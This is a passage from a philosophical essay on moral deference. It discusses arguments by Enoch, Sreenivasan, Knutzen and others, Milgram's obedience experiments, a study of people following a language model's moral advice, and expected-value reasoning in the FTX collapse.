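### Habits, stakes and actions

The accounts disagree about which cases of deference should worry us most:

| What deference puts at risk | One deferral or a habit | Trivial or grave matters | Belief or action |
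|---|---|---|---|
| Moral worth | Each deferral | Both | Action |
| Virtue | Mostly a habit | Basic questions above all | Belief and character |
| Fitting feelings | Each deferral | Matters that call for strong feelings | Belief |
| Autonomy | Each deferral | Both | Mostly action |
| Authenticity | Each borrowed conviction | Matters central to who one is | Belief |
| Collective governance | Mostly a habit | Matters that concern the community | Belief |
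| Full participation in morality | Mostly beliefs kept for years | Both, unless the danger is great | Belief |
| Practical deliberation | A habit | Both | Both |

Covaci's account directly explains why Gary, who uses Google Morals constantly, seems worse off than Melanie. The argument from moral worth implies only that more of Gary's actions lack full credit. But Covaci's account explains little about the tourist, whose single deferral about boxing already sounds odd. Perhaps no single account has to cover both cases. Fletcher's may explain why one deferral sounds odd, while Covaci's or Howell's may explain why a habit of deferring does harm.

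Hardly anyone would mind if a person asked someone else about a trivial matter, such as whether it is wrong to burp at the table. Understanding and conviction matter more when the question is grave, but so does getting the answer right. Knutzen thinks that someone deciding about life support should defer to another person if they have reason to believe that person would judge better.

When less is at stake, Knutzen compares moral agents to parents. Someone else might do a better job of raising a child, but that isn't a decisive reason for the parents to let them. Similarly, people may take ordinary moral risks to judge for themselves. The comparison is imperfect, because a child usually benefits from growing up with her own parents, whereas the victim of a moral mistake gains nothing from someone having made it independently.

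Finally, Melanie could give up meat on the ethicist's advice without adopting the ethicist's belief. Howell suspects that acting on someone else's moral judgement is also a problem, although he sees nothing wrong with wearing the shirt his wife recommends. But most accounts that concern belief don't apply to Melanie, because she has no borrowed conviction that could clash with her feelings or make her untrue to herself, and she can keep thinking about the question.

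She is still responsible for what she does, and Hills would presumably deny her full credit if her only explanation were that the ethicist told her to do it. But if she stops because she thinks even a small chance of doing something gravely wrong is reason enough to stop, she has weighed that risk herself.

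## The argument that one ought sometimes to defer

If Melanie is wrong about meat, animals suffer for her mistake. Most moral mistakes harm someone other than the person who makes them, whereas any loss of understanding or authenticity from deferring mainly affects the person who defers. In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that people ought to defer when doing so would lower the risk to others.

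### Enoch's argument

Enoch's main example is the colleague, called Alon, whose calmer judgements about wars Enoch later comes to share. Now another war has begun. Enoch thinks it is justified, Alon says it isn't, and Enoch has the deciding vote on funding it. The argument is:

1. Other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of wronging others.
2. Enoch has good evidence that Alon is more likely to be right about the war.
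3. So if Enoch votes as Alon advises, he runs a lower risk of wronging others.
4. Nothing Enoch would lose by deferring matters enough to justify the higher risk.
5. So Enoch ought to defer to Alon.

Covaci points out that "ought" here concerns what is reasonable given what Enoch knows. Even if Alon turns out to be wrong this time, Enoch will have done what he ought to have done.

Critics of deference will mostly resist the fourth premise. Enoch grants that understanding and autonomy may be valuable in themselves, but denies that anyone may put other people at greater risk to acquire them. He also thinks that doing so is self-defeating, because moral understanding is supposed to help people treat others well. A person who risks supporting an unjust war to improve her moral understanding can't have much of it.

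Enoch also rejects the excuse that deciding alone would make someone a better judge in future. This seems too quick, because future decisions affect people too. Suppose deciding alone raises a person's risk of doing wrong today by 20 percentage points, but the practice lowers her risk by one point in each of 30 later decisions that she will have to make without an adviser. She can then expect 0.2 more wrongs today and 0.3 fewer later. If the wrongs are equally serious, the duty to minimise risk favours deciding alone. But people rarely learn so much from one decision, and she could get most of the practice by forming her own view before asking for advice.

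Enoch accepts that deference seems odd. *Moral Deference*, a summary of his argument, traces this to the emotions that often go with moral judgements. These emotions respond to particular good or bad things, such as the deaths of civilians, and not to the mere fact that something is wrong. If Enoch votes against the war on Alon's word, he may avoid wrongdoing without being moved by the deaths. People feel similarly uneasy about any evidence that an act is wrong if the evidence doesn't show why.

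### A promise and a mortgage

An example makes the benefit of deferring easier to see. Nora, an office manager, has promised the directors to keep secret that they will cut Omar's job next month. At lunchtime Omar mentions that he is signing for a mortgage at four o'clock. If Nora wrongly stays silent, he may lose his home. If she wrongly warns him, the news may spread and cost other people their jobs. Nora thinks she should stay silent. Helen, a retired manager who knows the same facts and has nothing at stake, thinks Nora should warn him.

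Suppose Nora is right about such questions 70% of the time and Helen 90% of the time, and that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. In 100 such decisions, we would expect these results:

| | Helen is right | Helen is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nora is right | 63 | 7 |
| Nora is wrong | 27 | 3 |

They agree in 66 cases, so deferring makes no difference there. In the other 34, Helen is right 27 times and Nora 7 times. Since they disagree about Omar, the chance that Helen is right about him is 27/34, or about 79%. If Nora always follows her own judgement, she does wrong in 30 of the 100 cases. If she always follows Helen's, she does wrong in 10. On Enoch's view, nothing Nora gains by thinking for herself could justify the 20 extra wrongs.

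*Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs* (Reisner and Van Weelden 2015) gives an example which suggests that the four o'clock deadline is not the only thing that justifies deferring. Gillian, who is shipwrecked on an island at war, meets an inhabitant who may or may not mean to harm her. She can escape safely only by shooting him with a harpoon gun, and she has no time to think. She could use a device that shows her what a moral expert believes, or take a pill that speeds up her own reasoning so that she immediately reaches the conclusion she would have reached with plenty of time.

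The pill removes the time pressure and lets Gillian think for herself. But the expert is still much more likely to be right, so by choosing the pill she knowingly raises the chance of killing a man wrongly. Thinking for herself then seems like an indulgence that puts him at risk. The example assumes, though, that Gillian knows who the expert is, which may be the hardest thing for Nora to find out.

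### When more thinking won't help

Sliwa describes Anna, a journalist about to travel to a dangerous area. If she tells her family where she is going, they will be extremely worried, but if she evades their questions, she may be lying to them. She can't decide, so she asks a friend whose judgement she trusts. Sliwa thinks such advice is valuable because people are biased, get distracted and miss distinctions that others notice, and they know this about themselves. Covaci reports Julia Driver's suggestion that a readiness to defer may even be a virtue, though one people need only because of their limitations.

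Anna may mainly want reassurance, or facts about how families react to such news. But her friend might know no more facts than she does and still be better at weighing honesty against distress. If Anna has already thought as hard as she can, telling her to make up her own mind doesn't help her.

Sreenivasan defends deference without treating it as a regrettable second best. In his example, a man with a baby and a tiny flat has a poor cousin coming to town for a job interview. He could offer the cousin the floor, ask a friend with more room to put him up, or pay for a hotel, and he doesn't know whether generosity requires him to pay. Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity, says that paying would be excessive and suggests offering both the friend's couch and the floor and letting the cousin choose. The man believes her without seeing why she is right.

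Critics of deference would say that the host has missed a chance to understand what generosity requires. But if he couldn't have understood it anyway, he wouldn't gain understanding by guessing or doing nothing either. Sreenivasan concludes that in this case the value of understanding gives the host no reason against deferring, not even one that other reasons outweigh. If the host could have worked out the answer, he may be at fault for not trying, but he would be equally at fault if he guessed, so Sreenivasan doesn't count this fault as an objection to deference.

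This argument is convincing when a person can't come to understand the moral question themselves, but less so when they can. Few people are tempted to guess about a serious moral question, whereas a reliable friend's answer makes it easy to stop thinking. Covaci objects that habitual deference replaces deliberation, and this remains a problem even if guessing would replace deliberation too.

### Trusting people who have experienced an injustice

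Peter, the man who recognises only blatant sexism, comes from Karen Jones's paper *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999). He lived in a housing cooperative where some of the women had rejected several male applicants as sexist. He moved out because he thought it irresponsible to rely on judgements he couldn't endorse himself. Jones thinks he should have taken the women's word, and argues more generally that testimony is an important source of moral knowledge. Reviewing the paper, Wiland (1999) agrees that philosophers have neglected how people's moral views depend on what others tell them, but doesn't think Jones's main argument succeeds.

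Curtis gives a more everyday case, in which Ted goes to a party with Sally and notices nothing wrong. On the way home she says that one of the guests made her uncomfortable with some offhand remarks and didn't seem to respect the women there, but she finds it hard to explain. On Jones's view, Ted should believe her even though he was there too, because she is better at recognising sexism.

Enoch's argument supports Jones here, because if Peter votes on applicants by his own judgement, the women have to live with his mistakes. Part of their advantage over Peter may be factual, since they may know from experience what such remarks tend to lead to. To that extent his deference would be impure, and even critics of pure moral deference could accept it.

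Refusing to believe someone can also wrong her directly. Covaci reports a later argument of Wiland's that people who doubt a woman's moral judgement because of prejudice harm her as someone capable of knowledge, and that believing her can help to repair the harm. McShane makes a related point about close relationships. A man who always insists on working it out for himself when his wife tells him that an advertisement is sexist shows little trust in her. These arguments give reasons to defer that don't depend only on accuracy. But Peter could also show respect by asking the women questions and thinking about their answers, and they might prefer this to unexamined agreement.

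Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, argues that philosophers, who might claim an exemption because their work requires a critical stance, should also defer when marginalised people make moral claims about their own experience. On this view, philosophers who aren't marginalised can properly address some of these claims only by starting from trust and continuing to discuss them with marginalised people. The advice is harder to follow when people who have suffered the same injustice disagree about it.

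### Doubtful advisers and small advantages

According to Enoch, deference is a duty when someone "genuinely believes that another is more likely to be right". Taken literally, this would oblige a cruel leader's devoted followers to do as he says. The belief therefore has to be well founded. Sreenivasan requires that the other person be a more reliable judge and that the person deferring know this.

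The second condition raises the credentials problem, which Sreenivasan thinks is easier to solve for one virtue at a time. Anyone who knows what kindness is can recognise plainly kind acts, such as helping a frail neighbour across the road. If someone does such things more reliably than most people, it's reasonable to trust her on harder questions of kindness, which depend on the same considerations. But her record doesn't show that she can weigh kindness against justice or a promise. So if Helen is known only for her kindness, Nora can trust her about what would be kind to Omar but has less reason to trust her about the promise to the directors.

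Suppose Nora is only 60% confident that Helen is right 90% of the time, and otherwise thinks Helen is no better than a coin toss. Helen's chance of being right, before Nora hears her answer, is then

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

which is still slightly better than Nora's 70%. But if the alternative is that Helen has a grudge against the directors and is right only 30% of the time, the figure falls to 66%, and Nora should rely on herself. So doubt about an adviser weakens the case for deferring without always defeating it. It may also count against Nora, because if she is bad at recognising good judges, she may be bad at judging what to do about Omar.

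Without further limits, Enoch's argument would require Nora to defer even to someone who was right 71% of the time, and anyone with Google Morals would have to live much like Gary. But the argument covers only choices that could wrong someone, and Covaci notes that Enoch is mainly concerned with acting on another person's judgement, not with believing it. Knutzen calls the reason for Enoch's conclusion "especially compelling" but still finds the conclusion too sweeping, because Enoch lets so little count against deferring.

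People aren't generally obliged to make the risk to others as low as possible. Nora could lower it further by consulting ten more people or, when there is no deadline, by spending a week on every decision, but nobody expects this of her. If saving time can justify a slightly higher risk, perhaps gaining understanding can too, as long as the adviser is only a little more reliable than she is and not much is at stake.

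Zhuang (2024), in *Moral testimony: another defense*, proposes a different condition, which is that a person may accept someone's moral judgement if she can reasonably expect that she would have reached it herself. Suppose Barney wonders whether it is wrong to download films for free. His friend Lily, who shares his moral outlook, has thought hard about it and tells him that it is. Zhuang sees this as a division of labour, since Lily has done the thinking that Barney would otherwise have done.

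Enoch meets Zhuang's condition, because he always ends up agreeing with Alon. But Peter may not, since he might never see what the women see. If Helen shared all of Nora's blind spots, deferring to her would save Nora time without making her any less likely to wrong Omar. Zhuang's condition is therefore easy to accept, but it leaves out some of the cases where deference would do the most good.

### When an adviser claims enormous stakes

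Alon and Helen have good records, but another adviser might have no record and claim that the stakes are enormous. Extending Enoch's argument to such an adviser is a step not taken from Enoch. The result depends on whether we read the first premise as a duty to lower the chance of doing wrong or as a duty to minimise expected wrong, which is the chance of each possible wrong multiplied by its gravity.

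Suppose Nora is about to phone Omar when a man at the next table tells her that he has special moral insight, and that breaking her promise would be as bad as a million ordinary wrongs. He gives no argument, and Nora thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that he is right. If an ordinary wrong counts as 1, the figures are roughly:

| | Chance of doing wrong | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warn Omar | 21% | 0.21 + 1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10.21 |
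| Stay silent | 79% | 0.79 |

If Nora's duty is to lower her chance of doing wrong, she can ignore the man, because his claim adds only about a thousandth of a percentage point to the chance that warning Omar is wrong. But if her duty is to minimise expected wrong, his claim outweighs Helen's advice. If she trusted him even less, he could just name a bigger number, as Pascal's mugger did.

But a duty to defer that ignores how serious each wrong would be can't be right either. Suppose instead that Helen had advised silence and Nora had wanted to warn Omar, and that a wrongful silence would be ten times as bad as a wrongful warning. Silence would have only a 21% chance of being wrong, but its expected wrong would be 0.21 × 10 = 2.1, compared with 0.79 for a warning. Nora would have good reason to warn Omar even though Helen was more likely to be right.

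So Nora has to consider how bad a mistake would be without letting a stranger decide the matter by naming a number. Stricter conditions on deference wouldn't help, because she hasn't deferred to the man. She is almost certain that he is wrong, and his claim affects the calculation only because she gives it some credence. To keep his claim from deciding the matter, she needs a limit on how much a tiny credence can count, or a reason for her credence to fall as fast as the claimed stakes rise. Anyone who understands Enoch's duty as a duty to minimise expected wrong therefore also has to decide what to do about fanaticism.

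### Deferring now and looking for the reasons later

Knutzen takes a middle position, arguing for a presumption against moral deference that good reasons can override. If a decision isn't urgent, a person should suspend judgement and think further. If it is urgent, they may defer, but they should normally look for the reasons behind the belief afterwards, since Knutzen objects less to adopting a moral belief on someone else's word than to keeping it for years on that basis.

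Knutzen points out that the optimists' most convincing examples concern single decisions, which a person can reconsider later. The duty to reconsider has exceptions for people who lack the capacity for the necessary reflection and for those who can expect to be worse at it later in life. Even when deferring is right, Knutzen thinks some unease is reasonable, much as people may owe an apology for a harm they were justified in causing.

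Hills would let Nora ask Helen for her reasons and weigh them herself, but suppose that as four o'clock approaches she still can't see why they outweigh her promise. None of these philosophers discusses Nora's case, but their arguments suggest the following advice:

| | Advice to Nora |
|---|---|
| Enoch | Warn Omar, because Helen is more likely to be right. |
| Sliwa | Take Helen's advice, especially if loyalty to the directors may have biased her own judgement. |
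| Sreenivasan | Defer if she knows that Helen is the better judge. If she can't work out the answer herself, she has nothing to regret. |
| Zhuang | Defer if she expects that she would agree with Helen after thinking it through. |
| Hills | Use Helen's reasons to reach her own conclusion. |
| Knutzen | Warn Omar now, and try to understand the reasons later. |
| Covaci | Defer this time, but don't make a habit of it. |

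Most of this advice would lead to Omar being warned if Helen is known to be the better judge. Hills's advice might not, though Knutzen notes that even Hills thinks there are probably situations in which a person has most reason to defer.

Knutzen's advice seems the best for Nora, because Omar gets the benefit of Helen's better judgement and loses nothing if Nora thinks about the question at the weekend. If Nora then concludes that Helen was wrong, she shouldn't assume that her second thoughts are correct, since Helen still has the better record. She could take her objection to Helen and find out whether Helen has an answer.

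## What happens when people hand over moral decisions

Most philosophers who defend deference imagine a careful person who picks an adviser with a good record. People also hand over decisions under pressure, or to someone they have just met, and psychologists have studied this since the 1960s. Their results are hard to apply to moral deference because most experiments record only what people do, and people can obey an order without believing it is right.

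### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University they were taking part in a study of memory. Each volunteer, as the "teacher", tested a "learner" on word pairs and gave him an electric shock for every mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. To make the shock generator convincing, Milgram gave it 30 labelled switches and had each teacher first receive a real shock of 45 volts, according to Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment*. As the voltage rose, the learner protested, screamed, complained about his heart and finally fell silent. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter asked him to go on, and after repeated refusals told him he had no other choice.

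In this baseline condition, 26 of 40 men (65%) went all the way to 450 volts. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, still finds that rate alarming. But Milgram ran many other versions, and *Milgram’s lesser known experiments on conditions for dissent* (2025) points out that introductory courses often leave out the ones that reduced obedience.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
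| Baseline, with the learner in the next room | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher has to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives his instructions by telephone | About 20% |
| Two other teachers, both actors, refuse to go on | 10% |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 2.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to stop | 0% |
| Someone else presses the switches while the participant reads the questions | 92.5% |

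In Milgram's obedience experiments, hardly anyone gave the maximum shock when free to choose the voltage, so a wish to hurt the learner can't explain why most teachers gave it in the baseline version. The version in which the experimenter gave orders by telephone is more informative about deference. Some teachers gave weaker shocks than he had asked for and assured him that they were following the procedure. They seem to have wanted to avoid an argument, since they would have had no reason to deceive him if they had come to share his judgement that the shocks should continue.

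The version with two experimenters is harder to interpret. The teachers may have trusted the experimenter's judgement and stopped when a second expert contradicted it, or they may have wanted to stop all along and did so once they had permission.

### Partial replications

Ethical rules now prevent psychologists from repeating Milgram's whole procedure. In 2006 Jerry Burger stopped his version at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. About four fifths of the people who passed that point in Milgram's version went on to the end. In Burger's study, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's. In a Polish study published in 2017, 72 of 80 people (90%) pressed the tenth and last switch.

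Burger also had 30 people take over after watching another teacher refuse to continue. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching resource, reports that they obeyed as often as people who saw nobody refuse. This seems to conflict with Milgram's result for two rebels, but Burger's participants saw only one refusal, at a low voltage. His groups were also so small that they could reveal only a large difference.

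These studies suggest that people are still willing to follow such instructions. They can't show how many would have gone on to 450 volts, and they give little evidence of whether anyone thought continuing was right.

### Blind obedience, shared aims or disbelief

Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for the result. But according to FORRT, his own recordings and notes show that participants were far from emotionally detached. Many sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter, which they would be unlikely to do if they had stopped judging for themselves.

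Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam proposed a different explanation, engaged followership. Le and Caspar, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, summarise its prediction that people who identify more with the experimenter will obey more. On this view, teachers continued because they believed in the science and accepted the experimenter's judgement that it was worth the learner's pain. Obeying for that reason would be much closer to moral deference than obeying out of fear or politeness.

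Reicher and Haslam's main evidence is that people went along with appeals to the experiment but stopped when the experimenter said they had no choice. Robbins concludes that participants "obeyed everything except orders". However, the experimenter gave that order only to people who had already refused several times, so they were already the most likely to stop, whatever he said. Haslam and colleagues tried to remove this problem in 2014 by giving different people different prompts from the start. Appeals to science again worked better than the direct order. But the task was to pick insulting words for groups of people in photographs, which is very different from giving electric shocks to a man who is screaming.

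Perhaps many teachers didn't think they were hurting anyone. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an analysis of 91 conversations recorded just after the sessions, in which most of the obedient participants said they had continued because they believed the learner wasn't really being harmed. Gina Perry, who has reanalysed Milgram's archive, concludes that they made commonsense judgements about whether to believe what they saw. But after following orders to shock a stranger, they had an obvious motive to say they hadn't believed he was being harmed, so their explanations may not be accurate. If they were sincere, some may have seen through the deception, and others may have believed the experimenter's assurance that the shocks caused no permanent damage. The second group would have relied on him for a fact, as John relied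 on Stephanie about the charity, and not for a moral judgement.

A 2026 reanalysis makes it harder to believe that loyalty to science kept people going. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy studied 136 recordings from four versions close to the baseline. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Nobody who reached 450 volts followed the whole procedure throughout. On average, they broke the rules in 48.4% of their shock sequences, while people who eventually refused broke them in 30.6% of theirs before refusing.

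The most common violation among obedient participants was reading the next question while the learner was screaming. He couldn't have heard it, so he was bound to fail and receive another shock. Someone who cared about the memory study would have waited, because a question the learner can't hear doesn't test his memory. The experimenter rarely corrected these violations, and Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that his silence may have made participants feel trapped.

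The gap between the two averages may overstate how much the groups differed, because people who quit early gave most of their shocks while the learner was quiet, when violations were rare. Petrova notes that the tapes also can't show whether people broke the rules because they were frightened or forgetful, or because talking over the screams made it easier to continue. A frightened person might value the science and still follow the procedure badly. But the recordings fit poorly with the idea that obedient teachers had calmly adopted the experimenter's view that the study justified the pain.

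### Moral advice from a language model

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested how advice changed people's answers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after a stranger offers $300. The participants were in Britain, and a large language model, a program that generates text, wrote the advice. In the first study, 189 people read advice labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a philosopher. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice, and the label made no detectable difference. In the second, 490 people first consulted a chatbot that gave either useful or ridiculous advice, such as daily interpretive dance as a way to deal with lazy teammates. People trusted the ridiculous chatbot less,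 but its later moral advice moved them about as much as the useful one's. In the third, 663 people received only selfish advice. A bare recommendation moved them about 7 points towards selfishness, and adding good reasons made no significant difference. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price, moved them about 7 points the other way.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people deferred to each recommendation unless something about it looked obviously wrong. If so, they didn't meet Enoch's condition for deferring, since evidence that the adviser was unreliable hardly affected them. But a shift of 7 points is small, and people still leaned towards the altruistic answer on average after getting advice with good reasons or with no reasons. Most seem to have given the advice some weight without adopting it, like Wanda, who becomes slightly less confident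 when others disagree with her. The bare recommendation also came with a neutral summary of the dilemma, including the $300 offer, so some people may simply have thought again about the money.

### Why expected value approves double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and do it. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, and keep playing double or nothing, provided the new Earths were separate and added value. Cowen suggested he would end up with nothing, as in a St. Petersburg paradox. Bankman-Fried replied he might end up with "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

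One round is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths in expectation, slightly more than the one Earth at stake. Each further round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 again and the chance of survival by 0.51:

| Rounds | Earths if every round is won | Chance of winning them all | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 840 | 1.22 |
| 50 | About 10¹⁵ | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 |
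| 100 | About 10³⁰ | 1 in 2 × 10²⁹ | 7.2 |

The expected value keeps rising because the prize doubles each round, while the chance of winning falls by slightly less than half. Someone who counts every Earth equally therefore always has a reason to play once more, whatever she has already won. If she never stops, she will last about two rounds on average and is certain to lose everything eventually, so a plan to play forever is worth nothing. Yet there is no best point for her to stop, because adding a round always raises the expected value of her plan. Planning to play 101 rounds, for example, has a higher expected value than planning to play 100.

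No single round involves a tiny probability. A discounter who ignored chances below one in a million would accept each round if she considered it separately, but would refuse a hundred rounds considered together. The person who ranks prospects by expected square roots is a fanatic, but she would refuse even the first round, because 0.51 × √2 is about 0.72, less than 1.

A ceiling on utility makes a person stop eventually, though perhaps not soon enough. Suppose her utility for n Earths is n/(n + 1,000). She plays until she has 32 Earths, which takes five wins in a row and has only a 3.5% chance of happening. So someone who isn't a fanatic can still run a 96.5% risk of destroying everything.

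Gamblers usually avoid ruin by staking only part of their money. A formula that John Kelly published in 1956 gives the stake that makes a gambler's money grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, that stake is 2% of the gambler's money. In a Twitter thread in December 2020, Bankman-Fried considered someone with $100,000 who is offered a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Kelly's formula gives a stake of about $10,000, but Bankman-Fried said he would probably bet about $50,000, because his utility rose almost in proportion to his money.

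His reason was that he meant to give the money away, and a second million dollars might save as many strangers' lives as the first. This is a fair point about a donor whose gifts are small compared with the problems they address. It is less convincing for a donor with billions, who may run out of excellent projects and whose bankruptcy would leave many charities short of money at once.

It also assumes that the gambler loses only what he staked. Suppose he bets a million dollars of charity money at 51% odds. If losing also harms other people by the equivalent of 5% of the stake, the expected gain is

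0.51 × 1,000,000 − 0.49 × 1,050,000 = −4,500

so even someone who goes strictly by expected value should refuse. When the gambler is using customers' deposits, the harm to others is far greater than 5%.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX customers believed the exchange was keeping their deposits safe. But Bankman-Fried had transferred billions of dollars of their money to his trading firm, Alameda Research, and elsewhere. FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw more than it could pay. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

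A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Kaplan later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. His request for a pardon from President Trump became public that same week, according to The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case, including an order to forfeit $11.02 billion. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) gives 16 November as the deadline for the government's response.

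### Deference within effective altruism

William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders and a co-author of *Moral Uncertainty*, encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn a lot of money and give it away. He later advised the FTX Future Fund, which paid for projects meant to benefit future generations. Many members therefore had reason to trust Bankman-Fried because they trusted MacAskill and other leaders. *Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned some of these leaders about his conduct years earlier. Most members who relied on the leaders' good opinion of him didn't know about the warnings.

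Members had already been arguing about deference. Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2022 post *Deferring* distinguished adopting someone's view from going along with the decision of whoever is in charge. In January 2023, *Doing EA Better*, a long critique by an anonymous group of members, argued among other things that the movement deferred too much to a few prominent people. Such people also influenced who got grants and jobs, so members had a motive to agree with them, or at least not to disagree in public.

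Some effective altruists reply that their movement defers to its leaders less than comparable groups do. Churches, political parties and professions also have influential leaders, and few of these groups invite as much criticism. Effective altruists often criticize their leaders' arguments at length on a public forum, and in 2022 they held a contest with $100,000 in prizes for the best criticism of the movement. No leader can order members to change their donations or careers.

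This reply is plausible, but no study seems to have compared deference in the movement and in similar groups using the same measure. Public debate may also give a misleading impression, because people can argue fiercely about the value of future lives while taking it on trust that a donor is honest. A movement that asks people to choose careers based on unusual arguments may need more independent judgement than a church or political party.

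Members who trusted Bankman-Fried's honesty were mostly relying on others about a question of fact. They couldn't inspect FTX's accounts, and professional investors with far more access also missed the fraud. Thinking harder about ethics wouldn't have revealed it. Moral deference better describes members who accepted the priority of future generations because people they admired did, without being able to explain or defend it. FTX's collapse doesn't show that this priority was mistaken, but it made many members reconsider whom they trusted. In a December 2022 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, most respondents still trusted the movement's organisations, but over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures.

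### Whether philosophy caused the fraud

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, gave the best evidence that Bankman-Fried's moral views mattered. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in that theory. He also told her he would toss a coin that would destroy the world if he lost, as long as the world would be more than twice as good if he won. At the sentencing, Kaplan cited this willingness to gamble as part of Bankman-Fried's character. Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, but her account of the coin toss closely matches what Bankman-Fried had told Cowen in public.

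MacAskill condemned the fraud as soon as it came to light, and said that effective altruists should firmly reject the idea that the end justifies the means. He has since argued that Bankman-Fried probably didn't calculate that fraud would do the most good. He cites Eugene Soltes, a business scholar who interviewed dozens of convicted executives and found that they had seldom weighed the costs and benefits of their crimes carefully. Fraud is also common among people with no interest in moral philosophy, and very few effective altruists have committed it.

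Bankman-Fried's own words are limited evidence of his motives. Soon after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front, and he said a lot of it had. He later said he had meant the way companies present themselves to the public, not his giving. The appeals court found he had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on property and political contributions as well as investments. Some of that spending could have served a utilitarian plan, but ordinary ambition would explain it too.

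His legal defence also fits poorly with the idea that he knowingly bet everything. He said he believed that FTX had enough assets to repay its customers. White, who writes a newsletter about cryptocurrency, notes that Bankman-Fried used his own definition of solvency, though some of FTX's investments did become very valuable after the collapse and helped to repay customers. The Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* reports the court's ruling that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". If he did believe FTX could repay them, his mistake was overconfidence about the risk. Expected value reasoning makes overconfidence more dangerous, though it doesn't cause it. A person who reasons this way and thinks an even-money bet has a 51% chance of success,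 when the true figure is 49%, will stake everything on a bet that loses money on average.

His philosophy probably explains why he wanted to make billions of dollars to give away, since he had chosen his career partly to do that. It may also explain why he took larger risks than other traders with the same opportunities. There is much less evidence that it explains the lies. Even a utilitarian who went strictly by expected value would have had to count the harm to customers, the chance of getting caught and the damage to every cause he supported. But someone who thinks lying is wrong only when its consequences are bad has one less reason not to lie when he misjudges those consequences. Holden Karnofsky had warned effective altruists about this in September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed. He argued that trying to maximise anything is dangerous when people may be wrong about what matters,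 and that the movement depended on its members' moderation.
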